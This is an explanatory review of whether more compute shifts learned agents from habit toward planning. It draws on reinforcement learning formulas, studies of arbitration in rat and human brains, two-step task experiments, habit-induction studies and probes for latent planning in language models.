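# Does more compute shift learned agents from habits toward explicit planning?

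## Habits, planning and the kinds of compute

Animals, people and trained neural networks can choose actions by habit or by planning. An agent acting from habit relies on a stored tendency or a stored value, without working out at that moment what the action will lead to. An agent that plans predicts the consequences of several possible actions and compares them before it acts. Psychologists have long studied this difference in rats and humans, and computer scientists later encountered it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward by trial and error. Planning takes computation, and artificial agents now have far more of it than they once did. Whether more compute moves an agent from habit toward planning depends a good deal on where the compute is used.

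### A maze in which the food moves

Take a maze with two turns. At the start the agent goes left or right, at the next junction it goes left or right again, and each of the four routes ends at a box. Food worth 1 lies in the box reached by turning left twice. After many trips the agent has a stored value for each turn, and it simply takes the turn with the higher value. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard rule for learning such values, known as Q-learning:

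Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the reward that follows, s′ is the situation the agent reaches next, and "max" picks out the best stored value there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is what the agent got plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the stored value. With γ at 0.9, the first left turn ends up with a value of 0.9 and the second with 1. Turning right at the start has a value of 0.

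Now an experimenter moves the food to the box reached by turning right twice, and shows the agent the new arrangement without letting it walk there. The stored values have not changed, so the agent still turns left. With α at 0.5, the first trip without food cuts the value of the second turn from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the first turn at 0.9, because the error has not yet reached it. The second trip lowers the first turn to 0.675. Both values keep shrinking but never reach 0, so the agent will go left forever unless it sometimes tries a turn at random.

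A planner with a map of the maze computes the value when it needs it. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, set out the calculation, which for the best available course of action comes to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the reward the agent's model predicts, P is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all the places the action might lead. The planner applies the same formula to each Q on the right-hand side until it reaches the boxes. Going left now yields 0 and going right yields 0.9, so the planner turns right on its first trip. The first agent could not do this at any setting of α, and Russek and colleagues stress that the two agents differ in kind rather than in speed of learning.

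The first formula is an example of model-free learning, which gets action values directly from reward. The second is model-based and computes them from a model of what leads to what. Model-free and model-based learning don't always correspond to habit and planning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some accounts tie habits to repetition alone, not to model-free learning. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) distinguish decision-time planning, which uses the model to select an action, from background planning, which uses it to update a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. Sutton and Barto's simplest example of background planning picks a situation and an action at random, uses the model to predict what would follow, and applies the Q-learning rule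 above to the result. An agent that did this overnight could turn right at the junction in the morning without working anything out, so its choice would be a habit even though its learning was model-based. Below, "planning" means decision-time planning unless a source is discussing background planning.

Whether an agent plans is a separate question from whether it has one consolidated goal, meaning a single aim or consistent ranking of outcomes that guides it in every context. An agent can plan carefully toward whatever its contextual value heuristics (learned tendencies to pursue something when certain cues are present) favour at the moment, and training can direct an agent that acts purely from habit toward a single end. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also points out that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal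 but lack the skill to achieve it.

### What planning costs, and three kinds of compute

The maze has only four routes, but an agent that has five possible actions and looks five steps ahead faces 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences. Looking ten steps ahead raises that to nearly ten million. An agent with stored values compares five numbers, however far off the reward is. The count of sequences is a worst case, since many of them pass through the same places and a planner can reuse what it has worked out about them. It can also drop unpromising branches, or stop early and use a stored value in place of the rest. These shortcuts introduce errors, which Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, treat as noise that builds up with every step of search. In their model, a deep search can therefore be less reliable,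 as well as slower, than a well-practised stored value.

"More compute" can mean three things here. Training compute is what an agent uses while it learns. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network trained on 250 million moves of a puzzle game. Model size is the number of adjustable parameters in the network. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compares language models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Test-time compute is what a trained agent uses for a single decision. Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero, a program that searches through imagined futures using a model it has learned, 10 simulations per move in a simple maze game and 150 in a small version of Go.

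Experiments do not always vary network size, computation per decision and training length separately. A larger network usually does more computation per decision, and developers tend to train it for longer. Size could favour either habit or planning, because a larger network has room for more stored responses and for more steps of internal computation.

### Two opposed predictions

An agent should plan only when the expected benefit outweighs the cost. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) applies this rule to language-model agents, counting the delay and the instability of constant replanning among the costs. There the alternative to a new plan is the old plan, but the same comparison works for habit:

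value of the action after planning − value of the habitual action > cost of planning

When computation takes fewer resources, planning is worthwhile in more situations, so the agent should plan more. But training improves the habitual action, which reduces the benefit of planning and should make the agent plan less. This second effect is strongest when training consists of copying a planner's answers. In this process, called amortization, a network learns to immediately give the answer that a slower computation, such as search, would have found.

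Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, produced both effects in a single agent. They built a controller that repeatedly chose between a fast reactive network and a planner that could search to a short, medium or long depth. The reactive network had learned by copying the planner, but only on half of the tasks. Each step of depth took a fixed amount of time (half a move, by default), and reinforcement learning trained the controller to reach the goal as quickly as possible. The controller's inputs were the distance to the goal, its own recent choices, and the reactive network's uncertainty. On a box-pushing puzzle it took 24.3 units of time on average, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed depth of planning and 133 for always reacting. Across five tasks, the share of reactive choices ranged from 20 to 77 percent.

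The controller planned less when Labiosa and Hanna set a higher penalty for planning. In a further experiment on three of the tasks, they kept training the reactive network on the planner's actions. The controller called the planner in unfamiliar situations, and this training made those situations familiar to the network. By the end, the agent had stopped planning altogether.

That last result depends partly on the setting. The tasks came from a small fixed set, so the reactive network could eventually learn to handle every situation it would meet. Labiosa and Hanna leave open what happens in a world too big for the network to store good actions for every state, where planning might always remain useful. Their planner also had a perfect model from the start. In systems that learn their models, training improves both the planner and the habit, so the gap between them may not close. The compute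 required for planning was also not the only factor that mattered. A little randomness in the effects of actions raised the reactive share from about 45 to 70 percent, mostly by reducing the use of long plans, which the agent had to carry out to the end without observing the environment again.

### Four tests of planning

Calls to the planner were easy to count in that experiment because it was a separate module. Planning is usually harder to identify. The same action can come from habit, planning or both, so researchers need a way to tell them apart.

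The maze illustrates the oldest test: change what an outcome is worth, or change one part of the environment, and watch the agent's first choice. (Psychologists use a version on animals, called outcome devaluation.) An agent running on stored values carries on as before. But an agent can pass without planning. Russek and colleagues simulated one that stores neither action values nor a step-by-step map. For each place s it stores M(s, s′), how much time it can expect to spend in every other place s′ later on, with distant visits discounted. The value of s is then a single weighted sum,

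V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) w(s′)

where w(s′) is the reward available at s′. The simulated agent explored a maze at random, and the researchers then placed it repeatedly at a spot with a new reward. That changed one w, and on the next run from the start it took the shortest path. A barrier defeated it. Having met the barrier only from the adjacent square, it still headed straight for the blocked passage, because the stored expectations for earlier squares had not changed. A full planner takes the detour. So a blocked path is a harder test than a moved reward, though even that is not watertight, since an agent with enough time to replay its experience between trials can update its stored values and pass both. Failure is ambiguous too. The agent may be able to plan, while arbitration, the process that decides how far habit or planning controls a given choice, has left this one to habit.

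Another approach is to give the agent extra thinking time. A planner can use it to look further ahead or check more options, whereas a simple lookup gains nothing. Bush and colleagues' puzzle-playing network belongs to a type that plays better with extra computation, but they regard this as only a partial answer to whether it plans, because another mechanism could produce the same improvement. For example, a network might need several passes to recognise a pattern. An agent that doesn't improve with extra time may still be planning. It may already have found the best plan, or its model may be so poor that looking further compounds the errors.

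Where search is a separate part of the program, researchers can remove it and measure how much worse the agent performs. Hamrick and colleagues built versions of MuZero that used search for learning, for choosing moves while gathering training data, for choosing moves in the final evaluation, or for some combination of these. Separating the uses matters because of amortization. A trained agent that performs almost as well without search may still have learned most of its behavior from search during training. Removing search also doesn't show whether the remaining network does some lookahead itself.

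For that, researchers have to find a plan inside the network and alter it. They usually begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Bush and colleagues trained such probes to predict which way the agent would later push a box off each square. They also trained probes on the raw picture of the board, to check that the first probes were reading the answer from the activations rather than computing it.

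Reading an agent's future actions this way does not prove that it plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, though the task needs no planning. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two reasons a language model's current computation may help with later words. The model may compute something now because it will help later, which they call pre-caching. Or what it computes for the present word may happen to be useful, and readable, later on, which they call breadcrumbs. To separate the two, they trained models so that errors on later words could not shape the computation at earlier ones. On an artificial task that required advance preparation, these models did far worse than ordinary ones. With GPT-2, a small language model, the difference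 on ordinary text was slight, which suggests breadcrumbs.

The more direct check is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Hanna and Ameisen asked language models to continue a children's story with a sentence introducing a new animal. A probe could often predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything; on one model it scored 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the choice of animal had been fixed by then, the other animal should have appeared. It did so in under 10 percent of cases for every model they tried, and the model usually still wrote the original animal.

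Interventions can miss plans too. That swap changed only the last position of the prompt, so a plan held elsewhere would have survived it. A forceful change can also ruin the output without showing whether the model had a plan. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count a language model as planning for a later word if suppressing an early representation of that word removes it from the text and changes the words leading up to it. If the suppression produces gibberish, or the word was already in the prompt, they record the case as "can't say".

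Such a result may not establish planning by every definition. Bush and colleagues require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. A language model that settles on a rhyme early and builds the line toward it meets the first and third conditions. The definitions that Nainani and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen use do not require the model to have compared that rhyme with any other.

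## How brains choose between habit and planning

A rat that presses a lever for food may be predicting that food will follow, or it may just have a strong tendency to press. Outcome devaluation is the standard way to find out which. In a typical experiment, as Daw and colleagues describe it, a hungry rat learns to press a lever that drops a food pellet into a tray, and then to reach into the tray and eat. The experimenters then make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. Next, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses. They deliver no food during this test, because a rat that pressed, ate and felt disgust could learn to stop pressing. A rat that presses less must be combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having.

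After moderate training, rats press much less for spoiled food, but after extensive training they press about as often as rats whose food the experimenters left alone. It is less clear whether long practice does the same to people. However, rats that have two different actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Reaching into the tray, the last step before eating, also seems to stay sensitive when lever pressing no longer is, though the evidence for this is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduce, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

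Experiments with lesions, or deliberate damage to part of the brain, suggested that habit and planning depend on separate systems. One region involved is the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives dopamine, a chemical messenger important in learning from reward. Rats with damage to its outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, learn the task more or less normally but stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. If the damage is to the inner part, or to the prelimbic cortex at the front of the brain, even moderately trained rats keep pressing for spoiled food. Each system can therefore control behaviour when the other is missing. Shutting down another frontal area, the infralimbic cortex, makes overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again, so they had evidently kept the ability to plan even when it no longer controlled their lever pressing.

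### Acting on the more certain estimate

To explain this pattern, Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the brain follows whichever system is more certain, a model-based planner or a model-free habit system. Both systems estimate the chance that an action will eventually lead to reward. Each keeps a distribution of possible values for that chance, and the variance of the distribution measures the system's uncertainty. For each action, the brain uses the mean estimate from the system with the smaller variance. This uncertainty comes from not knowing the chance of reward, so it can be low even when the outcome is random. For example, a player who knows that a slot machine pays out exactly half the time is certain of its value but can't predict the next result.

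With little data, the planner's estimates are more certain because it learns more from each trial. Once it learns where an action leads, it updates its estimates for every earlier action on the route. With stored values, that information moves back one step at a time, as it did in the maze. Daw and colleagues started both systems at the same level of uncertainty, and in all their simulations the planner had the more certain estimates early in training.

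Practice makes both systems more certain, but only up to a point. In the model, the world may change, so old observations gradually lose their relevance and each system has only limited recent evidence to work from. The planner uses that evidence better, and would always remain more certain than the habit system if its calculations were exact. But it has to skip some branches of a large tree, so the model adds variance for each step of search and none for looking up a stored value.

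As an invented example, suppose each step of search adds 3 units of variance, or only 1 if computation takes fewer resources. Pressing the lever is two steps from food, and reaching into the tray is one.

| Situation | Planner's variance | Habit system's variance | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early in training | 20 + 3 + 3 = 26 | 60 | Planning |
| Lever, after long training | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 8 | Habit |
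| Tray, after long training | 4 + 3 = 7 | 8 | Planning |
| Lever, after long training, cheaper search | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 8 | Planning |

The rats with two actions and two foods also fit this pattern. Their experience is spread over more situations, so they have less recent evidence about each one, and their case stays similar to the first row however long they train.

In this model too, more experience and faster computation have opposite effects. Experience reduces ignorance in both systems but not the search error, so it eventually favours habit. Faster computation would let a brain skip fewer branches in the same time, so habit would take over later or not at all. Daw and colleagues treat a planner with no computational limits as the ideal that both real systems approximate. In their account, both systems pursue the same reward, and habit takes control when it is likely to be more accurate.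 They therefore reject the idea that habit is an irrational impulse that interferes with reason.

The model fits the broad pattern of results in rats, but Daw and colleagues did not try to match exact response rates, and they assumed the search error, which nobody had measured. The model also saves no computation, because the planner works out its answer on every trial, even when the habit system ends up in control.

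### The two-step task

Devaluation happens once, and the experimenters then watch what the animal does. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task for people that repeats a similar test many times. Seventeen adults played 201 rounds each. In every round they chose between two symbols, labeled A and B here, which led to either a pink or a blue screen. A led to pink 70 percent of the time and to blue 30 percent, and B did the reverse. On the second screen they chose between two more options and either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so the players had to keep learning.

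The informative rounds are those in which a player chooses A and lands on blue by the rarer route. If the player wins, a habit learner chooses A again because A has just led to a reward. A planner raises its estimate of blue's value and switches to B, which is more likely to lead there. If the player loses, the habit learner tends to leave A and the planner tends to stay with it. After a common route, the two make the same choice.

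Suppose the best option on each screen seemed to have a 50 percent chance of paying out, and the win raises the estimate for blue to 60 percent. The planner then computes:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

Suppose also that the win raises the habit learner's stored value for A from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves B at 0.5. Daw, Gershman and colleagues modelled people's choices as a weighted mixture of the two kinds of value:

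Q(a) = w × Q_planning(a) + (1 − w) × Q_habit(a)

The player is a pure habit learner when w is 0 and a pure planner when w is 1. With the numbers above, the player favours A until w passes about 0.71.

The real players behaved like a mixture of habit and planning. Their median w was 0.39, and the middle half of them ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. On average, a win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect was weaker after a rare transition. The mixed model also fit their choices better than either system alone. The model assumes a constant blend, but a player who switched between pure habit and pure planning could produce a similar average, so a w of 0.39 doesn't mean that people planned in 39 percent of rounds.

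The players did the task in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The signal in one part of the striatum, the ventral striatum, reflected values from both model-free learning and planning, and it reflected planning more in players whose choices showed more planning. Researchers had previously linked this region to the prediction error of model-free learning, and on the standard view its signal should not have reflected planning at all. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea of two fully separate systems. Daw and colleagues suggest that the planner's predictions may help to train the habit system, which would be amortization inside a brain.

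Some of this training could happen between choices. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, point to neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, that fire when an animal is in a particular place. During rest and sleep, these neurons repeat the sequences in which they fired earlier. If this replay serves as background planning, spare computation during rest would improve habits and perhaps reduce planning when the animal next has to choose. The evidence is still indirect. Replay shows that the brain has suitable material for practice, and the blood-oxygen signal from the striatum probably mixes several sources, so researchers cannot attribute all of it to dopamine.

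Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, came closer to repeating the lesion experiments in humans. They temporarily disrupted an area on the right side of the frontal cortex, and people's choices became more model-free. Disrupting the matching area on the left impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. Together with the rat lesions, this is some of the better evidence that planning depends on particular brain areas, because the researchers changed the brain and observed the effect on behaviour.

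### The price of thinking time

Rats at a junction often stop and look from one path to the other before they choose, and they do this less after extensive training. The 2005 model cannot easily explain why, since its planner never stops working. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built a model in which the brain starts to plan only when planning is likely to repay the time it takes. The habit system answers almost at once. The brain works out an action's value by planning only if

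value of perfect information > average reward rate × thinking time

The left side is the reward an agent can expect to gain from learning the action's true value. The agent estimates it from the spread of values the habit system already holds. Learning the true value helps only if it could change the choice, either because an action that looked worse turns out to be the best or because the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the second-best. The right side is the reward the agent could have earned by acting instead of thinking.

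Suppose a rat can press one of two levers. Its habit system assigns the left lever a value of 0.6 with no uncertainty. The right lever has an average value of 0.5, but its true value is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If planning reveals 0.2, the rat presses left, as it would have done anyway, and gains nothing. If planning reveals 0.8, the rat switches to the right lever and gains 0.2. The expected gain from planning is therefore 0.1. If the rat has recently been earning 0.05 per second and planning takes three seconds, it would forgo 0.15 by planning, so it acts from habit. If planning took one second, it would forgo only 0.05, so it would plan. With the same levers and training, the rat plans only if planning takes less than two seconds.

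Faster planning does not help once practice has removed the uncertainty that could change the choice. If the rat has learned that the right lever is worth either 0.4 or 0.6, that lever can at best tie with the left one, so planning gains nothing at any speed. In a richer environment, the rat also gives up more reward while it plans. If rewards come at 0.2 per second, one second of planning loses 0.2, and the rat goes back to habit. An agent that became faster at everything might also earn more reward per second, which would cancel part of the advantage of faster planning.

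Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever experiment with 40 training trials and with 240. After 40 trials, the agent was still planning, and it reduced its pressing as soon as the food lost its value. In the longer training, planning time fell to zero after about 100 trials, and the agent at first kept pressing for the devalued food. Because the test delivered no food, the average reward rate fell. The agent then gave up less reward by taking time to think, and it began to plan again.

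The model also explains why rats with two equally good foods stay sensitive, but its explanation differs from the 2005 model's. The two stored values remain so close that knowing them exactly is always useful. If one food were clearly better, Keramati and colleagues would expect habit to take over eventually, whereas they read the 2005 model as implying that planning should persist. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

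Keramati and colleagues' rule assumes that planning gives "perfect information" about an action's true value, which cannot hold when the planner is new to the task. Even their simulated planner searched at most three steps ahead and then used stored values. The predicted thinking times are also only roughly right. They rise in proportion to the number of options, while people's reaction times rise with the logarithm of that number.

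### Tracking which system is reliable

Both models describe what arbitration should achieve. Unlike the papers that proposed them, *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) looked for arbitration in the brain. In its model, control depends on how well each system has been predicting. The habit system makes errors about reward and the planner makes errors about where actions lead, so in the two-step task a rare transition would produce a larger planner error than a common one. A system with smaller errors counts as more reliable, and the more reliable system gets more weight when the two systems' values are mixed. As Kool and colleagues explain, reliability is measured for each system as a whole, while the 2005 model compares the two systems separately for every action. The 2014 model also includes a fixed bias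 toward habit to account for the effort of planning.

People made a series of choices in an fMRI scanner. The researchers fitted the model to those choices to estimate each system's reliability on every trial. They found that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, toward the side of the frontal lobe, rose and fell with these estimates. A later experiment, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, found the same area again on both sides of the brain. The area's activity most closely followed the reliability of whichever system was more reliable on that trial. According to the review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience*, the mixed value that guides the choice appears in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

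An area that decides between two systems would need this kind of information, and finding the signal twice makes a fluke less likely. But activity that matches a model's estimates does not prove that the area decides between the systems. Smittenaar and colleagues intervened on brain activity, but in a different part of the prefrontal cortex.

Under this rule, computation that takes less time or effort could give the planner more control only indirectly, by making the planner's predictions more accurate or by reducing the bias toward habit.

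### Raising the stakes

If people plan more when more money is at stake, arbitration must depend on something besides uncertainty or reliability, because a larger prize does not make either system's predictions more accurate. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, proposed that the brain compares how much reward each system brings in the current task, after subtracting a penalty for the extra effort of planning.

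The original two-step task was a poor test of this because planning barely increases earnings in it. The first choice has too little influence on the final reward, and a single win or loss is weak evidence of an option's true odds. In simulations, agents that planned more earned no more, and a study of 197 people found no reliable link between planning and earnings either. In a newer version of the task, each round starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second. The planets give points in amounts that drift over time. A planner that discovers a high-scoring planet can fly there from either pair, but a habit learner has to learn the right ship separately for each. In this version, people who planned more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.55 among 184 people.

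Kool, Gershman and Cushman adapted this version and told players at the start of each round whether its points would count once or five times. The median weight on planning was 0.65 at low stakes and 0.87 at high stakes. They then gave a second group the original task with the same change in stakes. The median rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the players varied so much that the difference was far from significant. The stakes still affected this group, whose choices became less random when more points were on offer, as in the first group. The analysis allowed for that change in randomness, so the change cannot fully explain the rise in planning in the newer task.

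Weighing the gain from planning against the effort it takes would produce this result. If planning gains 0.1 points per round but takes effort equivalent to 0.3 points, it isn't worthwhile. When points count five times as much, the gain becomes 0.5 and planning is worthwhile. In a task where planning gains nothing, multiplying the points by five makes no difference. By the same reasoning, if computation takes less effort, planning becomes easier in every task, but behaviour should change only where planning brings in more reward than habit does.

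Kool and colleagues count these results against all the earlier rules, including Keramati and colleagues' rule based on thinking time. However, that rule might explain some of the results. If a player's stored values were multiplied by five for a high-stakes round, the value of perfect information would also be five times larger, while the average reward rate over many rounds would stay about the same. The rule could then produce more planning. But it would also do so in the original task, because it assumes that planning gives the right answer, so the second group of players is harder for it to explain.

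Kool and colleagues also object that working out whether to plan could take as much effort as planning. Keramati and colleagues' rule partly avoids this problem, because it needs only a short formula and numbers that the habit system has already stored. Kool and colleagues instead suggest that the brain skips the calculation and learns from experience how worthwhile each system is in a given task, much as it learns the value of pressing a lever. The decision to plan would then itself be a kind of habit. Labiosa and Hanna's controller learned when to call its planner in a similar way.

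If people learn when to plan, their past tasks should affect how much they plan in new ones. *When models matter* (2026) tested this by varying how often the starting point changed from one round to the next during training. Frequent changes make planning more useful, because a habit learned from one starting point doesn't help at the other. People who trained with more frequent changes planned more in a later test.

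## What practice, skill and mental capacity do to human planning

Researchers cannot easily give a brain more computing power, but they can reduce how much is available for planning by adding a second task. Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013), in *The Curse of Planning*, did this with people playing the two-step task, in which a win by a rare route leads planners and habit learners to make different choices. On some rounds, the players also had to remember two numbers that differed in value and in printed size. After the payout, they had to say which side had shown either the higher number or the physically larger one, so they needed to keep both facts in mind while choosing. On these rounds they relied heavily on model-free learning, and Kool and colleagues describe the influence of planning as virtually absent. The same people planned more on the other rounds, so a fixed difference in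 ability or knowledge cannot explain the change.

Practice can remove this effect. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) spread the experiment over three days. One group of 22 people played with and without the numbers every day. On the first day, the weight on planning, w, was 0.12 lower when they had to remember the numbers. By the third day, w had risen by 0.32 on those rounds and by 0.11 on the others. Another 23 people practised the two-step task alone and first saw the numbers on day three. Their w was about the same with and without the numbers. They scored 83 percent on the number questions, close to the first group's 82 percent on its first day, so they had not ignored the numbers. The numbers still made their choices more random and less responsive to the latest reward.

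Economides and colleagues suggest that practice may make the calculation more efficient or move it to other brain areas. People may also use the end of each round to work out their next choice and store it. That would be background planning, and the choice itself would be a habit that looks like planning.

In *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues, 2019), 20 people completed five weekly sessions without a second task. Their planning and model-free learning changed little, and they did not earn more over time. Practice may therefore make planning easier without making people plan more, especially in a task where planning barely increases earnings.

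### Harder tasks

Remembering numbers reduces the computation available for planning. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that instead increased the computation planning needs. Twenty-four adults made two choices per round to collect tokens of three colours. At the start of each round, the screen showed the tokens' cash values, which changed every round. The second choice offered either two or four options. In some blocks, an action led to its usual destination 90 percent of the time, and in others it led to either of two destinations with equal probability.

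People's choices came closer to those of an ideal planner when there were four options, even after a correction for the number of options. The researchers had instead expected the extra options to overwhelm planning and push people toward habit. When they compared 117 versions of their arbitration model, extra options shifted control toward planning in the version that fit best. When the destinations were also unpredictable, people fell back on model-free learning. Planning was less useful then, since no action could lead to a chosen destination more than half the time.

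*Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2018) found that people relied more on habit when planning became harder but the reward for accuracy stayed the same. This may be compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because their extra options also made habits harder to learn. With four options instead of two, people try each one less often, so its stored value is less accurate. If the extra options hurt habit more than planning, a harder task can favour planning even though planning takes more effort.

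### From childhood to adulthood

In *From Creatures of Habit to Goal-Directed Learners* (2016), Decker, Otto and colleagues gave children, adolescents and young adults a version of the two-step task in which spaceships flew to planets with treasure. All three groups showed model-free learning. The children showed no planning, the adolescents showed some, and the adults showed more.

More mental capacity seems to produce more planning here, although the children may have been able to plan and had little reason to, since the standard task hardly rewards it. Smid, Kool and colleagues (2023), in *Computational and behavioral markers of model-based decision making in childhood*, used a version in which planning earned more reward. Their 85 children, aged 5 to 11, did show signs of planning, and the older ones planned more. Unlike adults, however, the children did not adapt the balance between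 planning and habit to the situation, so at least part of what develops later is this ability to adapt, known as arbitration.

Children may also know the task less well than adults do. According to *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (2026), children and adolescents form less detailed representations of how an environment is organised than adults do. A child could therefore score poorly on a planning test even if they planned perfectly with what they knew.

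### Five attempts to create habits

In the lever experiments, long practice made rats insensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found the same effect in 31 people who pressed buttons for snacks. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments that failed to find it in people, two of which closely repeated the 2009 procedure.

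| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.0 |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 4.0 |
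| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.7 |

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are if the length of training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation than if it does. Values near 1 are inconclusive, and values above 3 count as moderate evidence of no difference. To devalue an outcome, the researchers disconnected one shock electrode, removed one earphone, announced that some coins now lost points, or let people eat one snack until they wanted no more. People responded sensibly in all five experiments. In the first, they cut their responses by 74 percent for the disconnected electrode and by 2 percent for the live one.

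The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but its most heavily trained group was no less sensitive to devaluation than its least trained group. De Wit and colleagues accept that even longer training might have had an effect. They also point out that the 2009 participants lay in a noisy and possibly stressful brain scanner, which could have weakened their ability to plan. On this view, practice builds habits that healthy people can usually override.

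More recent attempts have had mixed results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and it did not reveal habits either. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports success with longer training through a phone app. Positive results need checking too. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) warns that weak devaluation can make a goal-directed action look like a habit, since people who still want the outcome a little have a reason to keep responding.

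### Habits that appear under time pressure

*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) that looked for habits people normally override. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials, just enough to learn the rule. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. The group with more practice pressed the old key more often when people had to respond quickly, but the groups did not differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds.

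Long practice had therefore formed a habit, but people with enough time did not act on it. An experiment that allowed unlimited time would not have detected this habit, which may partly explain why de Wit and colleagues' experiments failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes related work in which heavily trained people took longer to give the new response even when they got it right.

Time pressure does not reveal habits in every test, though. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared a test that swapped keys with one that devalued outcomes. When keys were swapped, people made more habitual responses with only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare than with more time. In the devaluation test, they made more when they had more time. This may be because the devaluation test requires people to hold back, so anyone who has not had time to press at all appears free of habit.

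The slower response in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment also may not involve planning, because after the swap people could follow a new rule linking symbols to keys without predicting any consequences. The experiment is good evidence that an old habit can survive and compete with newer knowledge, but weaker evidence that people spend the extra time planning.

### Experts at a board game

Practice has a different effect in four-in-a-row, played on a four-by-nine board. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to line up four wins. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* puts the number of unfinished positions at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶, far too many for a player to memorize a good move for each. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) found that stronger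 and more experienced players looked further ahead, in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app.

They inferred this depth from the moves, using a model of how a player searches. The model first scores a position by adding up features, such as unfinished rows of two or three pieces:

V = Σ wᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the player's count of a feature minus the opponent's, and wᵢ is the weight the player gives that feature. The model then picks the most promising line of play, adds the possible next moves, scores the resulting positions and uses those scores to update the values of the current moves. It repeats these steps, and a stopping parameter controls how large the search tree tends to grow. The model also allows for random errors and for features the player overlooks.

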